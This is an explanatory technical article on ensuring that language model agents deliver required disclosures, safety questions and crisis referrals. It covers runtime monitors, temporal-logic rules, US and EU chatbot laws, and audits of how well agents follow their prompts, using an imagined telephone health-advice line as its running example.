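# Guaranteeing Mandatory Content in Open-Ended Conversations with Language Model Agents

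## What it means to require content in a free conversation

Some conversations must include certain questions or statements, whatever else the speakers discuss. A bank checks who is calling before it discusses an account, a debt collector names the creditor, and a pharmacist asks about allergies before handing over certain medicines. Companies and health services now give some of this work to language model agents, programs in which a large language model (a neural network that continues text) holds the conversation and can use other software. Such an agent can discuss almost any subject a caller raises, but it can also finish a friendly, accurate call without asking a required question. Engineers need to ensure that each required item comes up in time in every conversation it applies to, while preserving the open-ended conversation that makes the agent useful.

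An imagined telephone health-advice line will serve as the example throughout. A caller describes a symptom, and the agent may look up the caller's medical record and then gives advice. It has five obligations, an obligation being one item that a conversation must contain:

1. The agent says at the start of the call that it is an AI.
2. It confirms the caller's identity before reading the record.
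3. It asks the red-flag questions, about signs of danger such as chest pain or trouble breathing, before giving advice.
4. It refers the caller to emergency help if a red flag or self-harm comes up.
5. It says when to seek further help before the call ends.

Every obligation has a deadline and a trigger, which is the condition that makes it apply. The start of the call triggers the AI disclosure, while only a red flag or a mention of self-harm triggers the referral. Coverage means that the agent met every obligation that applied in the call, so meeting four out of five counts as a failure.

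Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, describe a prototype that counsels pharmacy customers about emergency contraceptive pills, which in Finland require counseling but no prescription. Their project identified 35 goals and sub-goals for this one task. They deliberately count a conversation as successful only if it covers all the required topics and the customer gets the right set of pills. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) argue in *AgentLTL* that a clinical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications is wrong even when its recommendation happens to be right, because following the procedure is part of being correct in that setting.

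### How an agent produces a turn

A language model, in the definition of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. (The real units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

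A conversational agent runs this loop inside a second one. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before everything else. Speech recognition turns what the caller says into text, and the surrounding program adds that text and each reply to a running message history. *Conversation Routines* (Robino, 2025) describes this history, including the system prompt, as the model's short-term memory. Instead of a reply, the model can also produce a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch the record of this patient", which the program carries out before adding the result to the history. On the health line, reading the record is a tool call in a fixed format, which the program can refuse, whereas advice is ordinary speech, with no format to mark the sentence where it begins.

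Suppose the system prompt contains the line "always tell the caller when to seek further help". The line becomes part of the text on which the model conditions, but it only raises the probability of a closing that contains the advice. A warm goodbye without the advice is still possible, and nothing in either loop compares the finished call with the instruction. Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, so the same call would always get the same reply, but that reply could still lack the advice, and no two callers phrase things alike. Robino quotes an OpenAI guide that calls this behavior "soft" adherence and counts it as an advantage, since the agent can steer around dead ends. It probably is an advantage for a booking assistant, but it also lets an agent skip a red-flag question.

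*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that requirements hold up better than prohibitions ("omission constraints") as a conversation grows. But the requirements that lasted were ones the model had met in its last few turns, so its own recent output reinforced them. The health line's closing advice comes only once per call, with no earlier instance to copy, so the result is less reassuring there than the paper's title suggests.

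### Older systems that could not skip a step

Designers of dialogue systems had a way to prevent omissions decades before language models. In a finite-state system, the program moves through a fixed network of prompts. It controls the conversation, and the user has to answer in the order it sets, as *Conversational Agents* (2022) describes. Slot-filling systems, which go back to the GUS travel planner of 1977, made the order more flexible. The designer lists the facts the program needs, such as origin, destination and date, as empty slots. Jurafsky and Martin summarize the early commercial policy as asking questions until all the slots were full and only then querying the database. The program keeps asking while any slot is empty, so it cannot run the query before asking for every missing fact.

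A health line built this way would ask for the caller's name and date of birth, go through the red-flag symptoms one by one, and then give advice. It would never skip the question about chest pain. But if a caller said "my husband has just collapsed," it would ask the next question on the list unless its designers had planned for that statement.

*Towards a PURE Spoken Dialogue System for Information Access* argued early on that writing out the whole graph of a dialogue is cumbersome and sometimes impossible, and that the result cannot cope with unforeseen circumstances. *Domain Directed Dialogs for Decision Processes* adds that letting the user take the initiative multiplies the states. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), who build voice agents for debt collection, list further problems: classifiers that assume every remark belongs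 to a known set of intents, speech recognition errors that carry through the whole system, and another flow to write and maintain for every client.

The pharmacy project started with a graph of this kind, but the graph soon stopped being useful. The project's knowledge base lists "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", while a customer says "celiac" or "Crohn's". The language model that replaced the graph could match these terms. However, it tended to make confident errors when the conversation departed from the specification, and Sabel and colleagues report that it could then skip a step.

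### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who say that an agent guarantees a disclosure may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the guarantee holds by construction, because the program has no path on which the item is missing. For example, if the telephone system plays the recorded sentence "you are speaking with an AI" before it connects the model, nothing the model does can remove it. Claims of this sort often cover less than they seem to. The debt-collection agent speaks only from a catalogue, a finite list of approved sentences. This prevents it from uttering a forbidden threat but doesn't guarantee that it makes a mandatory disclosure, because the model still has to select the disclosure from the catalogue at the right moment.

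Or they may mean that a check enforces the rule. A separate program inspects each step the agent proposes and either blocks it or repairs it by adding the missing item in time. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) puts such a monitor in front of every tool call. Across 207 tasks and four models, it recorded no violations of the formal rules, while the other methods tested reached at most 93% conformance. These rules concern tool calls, where the facts are clear-cut. On the health line, a similar check could refuse to open the record until an identity tool had returned a match. Whether the agent has asked about chest pain, in whatever words, is less clear-cut. If another language model has to judge this, the enforcement is only as reliable as that model, which is why *Soteria* describes model-based guardrails as probabilistic.

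Finally, the guarantee may be statistical, meaning that someone has tested a sample of calls and shown that the omission rate is below a stated limit. If 300 randomly drawn calls all contain the closing advice, an operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one call in a hundred lacks it, since a true rate of 1% would produce a sample with no omissions only about 5% of the time. This guarantee covers the population of calls, so any individual caller may still not hear the advice. It also stops holding when the model, the prompt or the mix of callers changes. Statistical guarantees differ from the other two kinds even in the notation they need. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, notes that simple temporal logic can express yes-or-no rules over a single conversation but not a bounded rate, which requires counting.

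An agent that relies only on its prompt can provide only a statistical guarantee. Most real designs mix the three kinds of guarantee, so an auditor has to determine which one applies to each obligation.

### What 98% per item adds up to

If all five obligations apply to a call, and the agent delivers each item 98% of the time with omissions independent of one another, then 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, of such calls are complete, and about 96 in a thousand lack at least one item. With ten items, 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7%, are complete, and about 183 in a thousand are not. In general, N independent steps that each fail with probability ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N, a formula that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives for chains of reasoning. For 99% of calls to be complete, the agent must deliver each item about 99.8% of the time if there are five items,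 and about 99.9% if there are ten.

Omissions in a conversation are rarely independent, but assuming that they are causes only a limited error in the estimate. With five items at 98% each, the share of complete calls must lie between 90%, if no call ever lacks two items, and 98%, if all the omissions fall in the same calls. The estimate that assumes independence is near the bottom of that range, so clustered omissions mean more complete calls than the formula predicts. They also mean more calls in which several protections are missing at once. Such calls make up 2% of the total if all the omissions fall together, compared with about 0.4% if they are independent.

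Measuring the 98% with each item tested alone causes a worse error. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models up to ten formatting instructions in one prompt and tried to predict how often they would follow all of them. Multiplying success rates measured one instruction at a time missed the true figure by an average of 0.21 at five instructions and 0.34 at ten. Multiplying rates measured with all the instructions present missed by only 0.04 and 0.02. In a companion test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time alongside five others. The models are old and the tests used simple rules for a single reply, but a tester still can't assume that an item that passes alone will pass alongside the others.

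Single replies also lack the conversation history that makes omissions in a call tend to occur together. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a self-conditioning effect, in which a model's own earlier errors in its context make further errors more likely. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, and prompting it to check its own work did not fully remove it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), letting the model reason before it answers does remove it. Those experiments used tasks such as table lookups and running sums, so they are only suggestive here. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews more relevant studies of conversations, in which models settle early on a wrong reading of a vague request and struggle to recover. A health agent that mistakes a call for a simple prescription query could therefore omit both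 the red-flag questions and the closing advice.

Some calls are also harder than others. *Bank-World* (2026) ran each of 25 banking tasks eight times. The model listed as Sol passed eight tasks every time and five never. It had a 44% chance of passing a task twice in a row. If all the tasks were equally hard, that would imply about a 4% chance of passing eight times in a row, but the observed figure was 32%. Omissions may similarly be concentrated in certain kinds of call. A 2% omission rate could mean that every caller faces a small risk, or that the agent omits the content in nearly every call made on behalf of a small child.

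The obligations also depend on each other by design. If the agent never asks about chest pain, the caller may never mention it, and then nothing triggers the emergency referral. A reviewer would count one omission in that call, although the caller missed both the question and the referral.

### Why an omission is harder to catch than a forbidden statement

A reviewer can point to the sentence where an agent said something forbidden, but to identify an omission, the reviewer has to know which obligations applied and read the whole call to confirm that something required is missing.

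*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) separates two kinds of program property. Safety properties require that some "bad thing" never happens, and liveness properties require that some "good thing" eventually does. A safety violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone, whereas a required good thing can still happen in any unfinished run. An agent that must tell a caller when to seek further help hasn't broken that rule if it hasn't done so four minutes into the call. Elkoussy and Perez's checker for tool calls has the same limit. It can block a forbidden or premature tool call immediately, but a rule that something must eventually occur "cannot be refuted until execution ends", and they leave such rules for scoring afterwards.

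Some of the five obligations are more exposed to this than others. *VIGIL* (2026) sorts rules for agents into standard patterns, including precedence (this only after that) and response (after this, that must follow). Identity before record and red flags before advice are precedence rules. Breaking one produces a visible event, the premature lookup or the premature advice, and a program that recognizes the event can block it. The emergency referral is a response rule. Unless it has a limit such as "in the next turn", an agent that keeps chatting with a caller in danger has not formally broken it. The AI disclosure is due by the end of the opening. Only the closing advice stays open until the end of the conversation. Setting an earlier deadline therefore lets a program detect an omission while the caller is still there.

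Detecting an omission helps only if the monitor can act on it. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, builds on Schneider's proof that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. On the health line, for example, cutting off a call that lacks the closing advice makes the omission permanent. A monitor that can insert actions can hold the line when the agent is about to hang up and have the advice spoken first, provided it receives a signal before the call ends. Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot produce some actions, such as a signature that needs someone else's private key. Similarly, a monitor on a telephone call can have the agent ask for a date of birth but cannot supply the caller's answer. A caller can also hang up without warning, which is a good reason to have the agent say when to seek further help as soon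 as it has given its advice.

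## Turning a law or protocol into checkable obligations

A program can check a deadline only if someone has written it down precisely, and most laws and protocols are less precise than that. New York's law on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship with a user) is an example. Its one-sentence section on notices, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) page, requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice at the beginning of any interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The operator need not give the opening notice more than once a day. Each notice must state, in speech or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human.

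An engineer can split this sentence into the fields of a record. The triggers are the start of an interaction and the passing of three hours since the last notice. The notice can use any wording that tells the user no human is there. The exception is that a second interaction on the same day does not need an opening notice. The user does not have to acknowledge anything. The sentence does not specify whether a user who returns after two hours of silence is still in the same interaction, so whoever writes the record has to decide and note the decision.

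The record should also quote the official text, because summaries can be wrong. Plainstamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, a compliance reference page, says New York requires a fixed sentence in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, which must include a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion. The page cites a March 2025 bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), but the section now in force prescribes neither a sentence nor a type size. A tester who relied on the summary would fail an agent for giving a lawful notice.

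### Legal duties that differ in form

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but the triggers and deadlines vary.

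The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the disclosure only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot is human. A program can't evaluate that condition during a chat, so the simplest solution is to notify everyone. For users the operator knows to be minors, the law also requires a reminder at least every three hours. The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) sets the interval for minors at one hour. It also lets the operator use a permanently visible disclaimer instead, which a telephone agent can't show. The act took effect on 14 July 2026, the day Green (2026), in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*, reported signing it as governor.

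Deadlines can also change from one year to the next. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, deletes the three-hour reminder for minors. It instead requires a notice to children that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", without specifying an interval (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, the law also limits a child's continuous session to one hour, so an operator that kept the three-hour interval would almost never give a reminder. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date and 1 July as the start of most of the new duties. The old reminder so seems to lapse six months before its replacement begins, which is a good reason to give each record a start date and an end date.

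New York and California differ mainly in what triggers a crisis referral. New York's provision (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm, and a referral to a service such as the 988 hotline once the operator has detected it. If an engineer copied this literally, the obligation to refer would apply only when the detector raised an alarm, so a system whose detector never raised one would get a perfect score. California's trigger is the user's own expression, which is easier to check from a record because a reviewer can find missed cases by reading transcripts.

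California also bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a crisis protocol and publishes details of it. Both requirements concern the organization and can't be checked from a transcript, so they belong on a separate list. Starting in July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. The agent's log therefore has to record each referral, not just a single pass mark for the whole conversation.

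The health line probably falls outside these companion laws. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across interactions, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. The European Union's AI Act has no such limit. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must learn from the start of the first interaction that they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July mention the telephone as a channel and list healthcare voice assistants among their examples. They also say that an AI agent must disclose on whose behalf it acts. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that a spoken statement is enough in a voice interaction, but that a generic reference to an "assistant"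 is not. The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission wants that exception read narrowly, so a cautious operator would not rely on it.

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, written for human callers, requires a debt collector to say in the first communication that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information obtained for that purpose. In later communications, the collector need only say that they come from a debt collector. The required content therefore depends on earlier contacts, which the transcript of one call doesn't show. The act also generally forbids collectors to discuss a debt with third parties, so an agent must find out who has answered the phone before it makes the disclosure, and the record lists this identity check as a prerequisite.

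Medicare's marketing rules, as revised in 2022, required certain brokers and call centers to read a prescribed disclaimer within the first minute of a sales call, telling callers that the seller did not offer every plan in their area. A program can check this deadline with a timer, but the minute may run out while the caller is still explaining why they called. A deadline such as "before any discussion of a plan's benefits" would place the disclaimer where the caller needs it, but the program would have to recognize when that discussion begins, which is much harder than checking a timer.

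### Two complete records

For the health line, the AI disclosure and the emergency referral could look like this. The imagined operator chose several of the entries, and those go further than the law does.

| Field | AI disclosure | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Source | EU AI Act, Article 50(1), from 2 August 2026 | The line's clinical protocol |
| Trigger | The agent is connected to a caller, or a new person comes to the phone | The caller reports a red flag or mentions self-harm, in any words, at any point, about themselves or someone else |
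| Deadline | Before the agent's first question to that person | Before the agent says anything else |
| Wording | Free, but it must include "AI" and the name of the health service | The name and number of the emergency service are verbatim; the rest is free |
| Acknowledgment | None | The caller agrees to call or accepts a transfer; otherwise the agent repeats the referral once and then passes the call to a nurse |
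| Prerequisites | None | None; the identity check has to wait |
| Exceptions | None | An ambulance crew is already with the patient |
| Pass test | The audio log shows that both elements played in full before the first question | For every trigger that a reviewer finds in the transcript, the agent's next words name the right service, and an acknowledgment or a transfer follows |

Some of these entries come from considering ordinary calls. If a woman hands the phone to her husband, he hasn't heard the opening disclosure, and Article 50 concerns each person who interacts with the system. Callers also talk over recorded greetings, so the transcript may contain a disclosure that nobody heard. The test therefore uses the audio log. The prerequisite field matters most for the referral. An agent that asks for a date of birth while the caller describes chest pain is following the identity rule correctly,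 and only an explicit entry in that field gives the referral priority.

The exceptions field also has to cover prohibitions. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, applies from 1 January 2027. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 28 October. The law covers generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, with some exceptions for narrow business uses, so it could apply to a health line that takes calls from teenagers in New York. Among other features, it prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If the line's protocol required the agent to ask every caller about low mood, asking a fifteen-year-old could be unlawful.

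S9051B also restricts the use of health information that a minor gave in an earlier session. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, and the law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. A lawyer, not an engineer, has to decide which rule applies in such a conflict, and the record should then include that decision.

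### Order, response and eventual delivery

To test a record, a program needs a log of the conversation, which is a finite list of events in the order in which they happened. An event is something small, such as one question, one answer, one piece of advice, a tool call or a hang-up. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, has a version for finite logs. The rules here need only a few of its symbols:

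- ¬A means that A does not happen.
- G A means that A holds at every point from here on.
- F A means that A holds at some point from here on.
- A → B means that if A holds, B holds too.
- A W B ("weak until") means that A holds until B happens, or until the end of the log if B never happens.

| Form | Rule on the health line | Formula | Earliest certain violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | No advice until the agent has screened the caller | ¬advice W screened | At the first piece of advice |
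| Response | If the caller discloses a risk, refer | G(risk → F refer) | At the end of the call |
| Eventual delivery | Say when to seek further help | F help_advice | At the end of the call |

In the precedence rule, "screened" must mean that the caller has answered the last red-flag question. If the program recorded "screened" when the agent began to ask, it would miss an order violation, in which the agent starts one step before finishing another that must come first. The log must also record events within a turn separately. Otherwise, a turn in which the agent gave advice and then completed the screening would satisfy the formula, because both events would have the same position in the log.

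Under the response formula, one referral satisfies the rule for every risk the caller disclosed before it, but if the caller mentions self-harm again afterwards, the formula requires another referral. Oregon's companion law goes further. Tobey and colleagues report that it requires an "additional intervention" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. The record for such a law needs a second obligation, triggered when the user expresses suicidal thoughts again after the first referral.

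The response rule also needs the deadline from the record above. With the deadline added, the rule becomes G(risk → (¬other W refer)), where "other" stands for anything else the agent might say. A program can then block the first unrelated sentence after the caller discloses a risk.

The same method works for eventual delivery. A program can't block an omission that the agent may still correct, but it can refuse the tool call the agent uses to hang up. The engineer therefore replaces F help_advice with ¬close W help_advice, which means that the agent may not close the call until it has given the advice. This kind of condition is called a guard, and it must hold before a program makes a move or allows a tool call.

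The two formulas are not equivalent. If the agent closes the call, the guard ensures that the advice came first, so eventual delivery also holds. If the caller hangs up, the log contains no closing by the agent, so the guarded rule is satisfied even if the caller never heard the advice. Suppose that the agent closes 850 of 1,000 calls and callers end the other 150, including 50 before the advice. The guarded rule holds in all 1,000 calls, but only 950 callers heard when to seek help. An operator should enforce the guarded rule but report how often the original one holds, since a report on the guarded rule alone would show no failures.

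No rule about the agent's behavior can recover those 50 calls, because the caller can hang up at any time. The operator can reduce their number by tying the requirement to an earlier act. For example, the agent might have to say when to seek help before it moves on to a new subject. It could even say so before giving any advice, but it would then know less about the problem and have to speak in general terms. The operator could also require a text message after a hang-up, but that is a separate obligation with its own trigger, and it needs a number that can receive texts.

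The guard also sets no deadline for giving the advice. An agent that never tries to close the call never breaks the rule, and a caller may give up waiting. A deadline of, say, two agent turns after the main advice fixes this, and a program can check it by counting turns.

### A pharmacy protocol as a file

The pharmacy prototype for emergency contraceptive pills shows a professional protocol in structured form. Sabel and colleagues began with a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into goals and sub-goals. Five of the 35 goals and sub-goals outline the overall procedure: check the time since intercourse, check for contraindications, explain the side effects and how the pills work, offer choices, and give advice.

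The team then wrote the required content into a YAML file, a plain-text format for structured data. Each step has a name, a goal and a note on what makes it difficult. It also has a risk level from 1 to 5 with a description of what could go wrong, a validation rule for deciding whether the step succeeded, instructions for handling errors, and the next step. Adding risk levels to the health line's records would help testers decide where to look hardest. The file has no separate fields for a trigger, a deadline or exceptions. Only the "next step" entry sets the order, which suits a counter conversation with a fixed procedure better than a call in which an emergency may come up at any time.

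A validation rule for contraindications needs a lot of detail. The knowledge base lists some conditions with qualifications, such as asthma if the customer takes glucocorticoids. Customers are unlikely to volunteer that detail, so the agent has to ask a follow-up question. If a customer reports lactose intolerance and some of the pills contain lactose, the agent should ask whether the intolerance is severe. A test that checked only whether the agent asked "do you have any illnesses?" would pass a conversation in which the agent never clarified the answer. Sabel and colleagues also suggest using example dialogues to teach the agent to confirm an answer again when the customer changes it. A prerequisite recorded as complete can therefore become incomplete. If a caller to the health line first denies chest pain and later mentions some tightness, the agent has to screen again before it continues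 with advice.

The language model that talks to the customer also reads and follows this file, so a validation rule in it is an instruction to the model unless a separate program applies it. The prototype has had no systematic evaluation. During development the team identified some scenarios that the system should handle, but they say these are not a sufficient test and propose studies with human users. Their work shows how to write down a protocol in detail, but does not report how often an agent following the file completes all the steps.

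### Rules that resist formal statement

Much legal language does not translate directly into events and formulas. "Clear and conspicuous" describes how a notice appears to a listener, and "reasonable efforts" describes the operator's diligence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one bill defines a credible crisis expression as one that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others, "as determined through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". Keyword detection alone is the one method that would be easy to formalize, and the definition rules it out. Professional and company rules can be just as difficult to formalize. In one deployed agent, a program could check only 8 of 35 constraints.

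One solution is to replace a vague condition with a broader one that is easy to detect. If everyone gets the AI notice, the operator doesn't have to judge who would be misled. Similarly, SB 1119 lets operators either determine each user's age or apply most of the protections for children to everyone. The broader condition has a drawback when the required action is intrusive. A health agent that gave the suicide hotline number to everyone who said "this headache is killing me" would annoy many callers and might teach them to ignore referrals.

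Another approach is to divide the rule into parts that are checked in different ways. On the telephone, a program can check that the disclosure played in full, at normal speed, without the caller speaking over it. To find out whether callers understood it, the operator can ask a sample of them after the call. SB 1119 takes a similar approach to screens, requiring operators to test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features. For the part that depends on meaning, the operator can write a rubric, a list of criteria with conditions for passing each one. A person or a judge (a language model that reads the transcript) then applies it. The record should identify who or what decided each result, because a pass from a timer means something different from a pass based on a model's reading of a conversation.

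Some terms need an expert to define them before an engineer can use them. Oregon requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding how the chatbot intervenes with a user who remains at risk. A program can detect that the user has spoken of suicide again after a referral, but only clinicians can say what an adequate second response contains. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and the same phrase appears in the section on annual reports in California's SB 243. Tobey and colleagues' overview of the twelve laws lists only Oregon's and Hawaii's references to clinical practice, so an engineer working from it would miss California's.

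The laws also leave open how many failures are acceptable. An operator that refers 99% of users who express suicidal thoughts may well have made reasonable efforts, but New York's crisis provision sets no threshold. S9051B, by contrast, defines its prohibited features by what they do "at any point" in an interaction, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Brinsa notes that this leaves unclear whether a single unexpected output is enough for liability. The operator therefore has to decide, for each item, what counts as a pass in a single conversation and what share of conversations must pass.

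## How far prompting and training go

The easiest way to use a list of obligations is to paste it into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of instruction. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared a deployed agent's complete transcripts with its prompt.

### An agent audited against its prompt

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and led people through four daily sessions about their career plans. Researchers used it in two studies in 2025, first with students and then with a national US sample, and rewrote its prompt between the two. The 185 participants had 687 sessions with it, totaling 17,930 turns. Two people coded a sample of turns for what the speaker was doing, such as praising, advising or raising a doubt. The researchers tested language models against these human coders, then used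 the models to label every turn.

| Instruction | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Run the scripted ending | Both | Did so in 97% and 98% of sessions |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked for several answers at once in 39% of turns |
| Collect at least 15 responses per session | First | Reached 15 in 7% of sessions |
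| Do not be overly agreeable | Second | Praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged the user in 1.2% of turns |

Both prompts also contained fixed wording for users who mentioned self-harm or asked to stop early, and the agent used it in the few turns that called for it. This is encouraging for the health line's emergency referral, but so few cases can't establish a low failure rate. Five successes in five attempts, for example, would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The scripted endings provide much better evidence, although even a 98% success rate per item leaves too many five-item calls incomplete.

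The instruction to challenge users had no visible effect. The first study's prompt did not include it, and the agent challenged users in 1.1% of turns. The second study's prompt told the agent to challenge users regularly, but 55% of participants finished without receiving a challenge. The human coders agreed less about this label than about any other, but small disagreements could not make a regular behavior look this rare. Praise did fall, from 84% of turns to 52%, after the team replaced a mild caution with a firmer one. The participants had also changed, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

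Compliance also declined within sessions. In the second study, 82% of early replies kept to the length limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. The agent did worst in the activity that required three concrete steps with four details each, where it often asked several questions in one turn. The health line faces both problems, because its closing advice must be given when the conversation is longest, and its red-flag questions form a list that an agent is likely to ask all at once.

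### How to word an instruction

Nepal and colleagues advise prompt writers to state rules that someone can check from a transcript. The instruction "Avoid providing long responses" produced an average of 3.8 sentences per turn, while an explicit limit produced 2.3. They would replace the rule about agreeableness with a limit of one affirming clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They say someone would notice if the agent broke the new rule, but they don't promise that the agent would follow it more often.

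Their own results show that a checkable rule can still fail. The agent ignored rules about the number of questions and responses, although both are easy to count. The instructions it followed best had a recognizable trigger, called for one action in one turn and supplied the words, but the minimum of fifteen responses required it to keep count over a whole session. Two prompts are too few to prove that this difference explains the results, but it is a sensible guide for the health line. Listing the red-flag questions word for word and telling the agent to ask them one at a time before it gives any advice is better than telling it to "make sure the caller is safe."

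The instruction should also limit how often the agent repeats a request. The career prompts directed the agent to get a decision in each activity. In the second study, 15.3% of the answers to its requests were not decisions, and the agent almost always asked again. Participants who received more requests for a decision reported more doubt about their careers at the end. The requests may not have caused the doubt, since undecided people get asked more often. Still, an agent that has to obtain an answer needs instructions for handling "I'm not sure". On the health line, it could rephrase a red-flag question once and then pass the caller to a nurse.

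GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one might well score higher on every row of the table. Nepal and colleagues call their figures a dated baseline and recommend repeating the audit whenever the model changes. They suggest that when no prompt wording seems to produce a behavior, a second model should be given only the job of producing it, with a count of how often it does.

### Reasoning that the user never hears

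Many newer models reason privately before they answer, and this might seem likely to reduce omissions. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested the idea in simulated customer service, where the agent can see policies and records that the customer can't. They distinguish five kinds of information that a customer may need before making a decision:

- a correction of something the customer wrongly believes
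- the available options
- constraints, such as eligibility rules
- consequences, such as the amount of a refund
- helpful records that the agent looked up without being asked

In one test, five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, had to write private notes with a "think" tool before every step. The results were inconsistent. With the tool, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 73.3% to 65.5% on retail tasks but rose from 44.0% to 52.0% on airline tasks.

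In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop's system can cancel only whole orders. Without the tool, the GPT-4o agent explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. With the tool, the agent writes a note about the orders and the details it has to confirm, then asks the customer to confirm the cancellation but doesn't mention the constraint, and the customer agrees. Li and colleagues present this as a case of reasoning that the agent didn't pass on to the user. However, the note they print doesn't mention the constraint either, so the agent may have overlooked it while planning its next step.

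To find out whether missing information caused such failures, they matched failed runs that used the tool with successful runs of the same tasks without it, for a total of 214 pairs. In each failed run, they found the last reply that called for a customer decision before the agent first changed a record. Another model rewrote that reply to include what the successful run had disclosed, and the conversation continued from there. Among runs whose first change had been wrong, 11.7% now made the right one, compared with 6.1% when the reply was lengthened without new facts and 6.5% when the agent's private notes were added. The final outcomes barely differed, with about 20% of runs recovering after the missing facts were added and 19% after the reply was only lengthened. Missing disclosure therefore explains some wrong actions, but supplying it once rarely led to success on the whole task.

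Li and colleagues also added a short instruction to the system prompt, telling the agent to disclose as much as possible about the current records and any potential changes. Across retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate with the think tool from 52.3% to 57.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Both models had done slightly better than that with no tool and no extra instruction. Without the think tool, the instruction raised success rates by only 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

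These are rates of task success, so they don't show how often the agent disclosed any particular fact. "As much as possible" would also be a bad instruction for a telephone agent, whose callers can't skim. The health line's prompt should name the fact and the decision it affects. For example, it might require the agent to say how long a nurse will take to call back before asking whether the caller wants to wait. An auditor who can read the agent's reasoning should not count a warning that appears only there.

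### A form to fill in before speaking

Private reasoning may be more useful if the designer decides what it has to cover. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, have the model fill in a form before it replies. The designer writes the field names, many of them phrased as questions, and the model writes the answers. This repeats the relevant instruction immediately before the reply. Models tend to recall text near the end of their input better, and in a long call the original instruction is far from the end.

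The method comes from Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents in which each instruction pairs a condition with an action. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. For each instruction, the model copies out the condition, explains whether it currently holds and copies out the action.
2. It states whether the agent has already carried out the action, fully or in part, and whether the action is a one-time step or a continuing one, such as keeping to a certain tone.
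3. It decides whether the agent should act on the instruction now and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The program keeps the instructions that score 6 or more.
4. A second form covers tool calls, whose results may make further instructions apply.
5. A third form leads to the reply itself. The designer can add questions that check the draft, and the model writes a new one if the draft fails.

Parlant tells the model to treat a whole instruction as done even if the agent has carried out only some of the actions in it. On the health line, an agent told to "ask the five red-flag questions" could therefore ask two and move on. Writing a separate instruction for each question avoids this.

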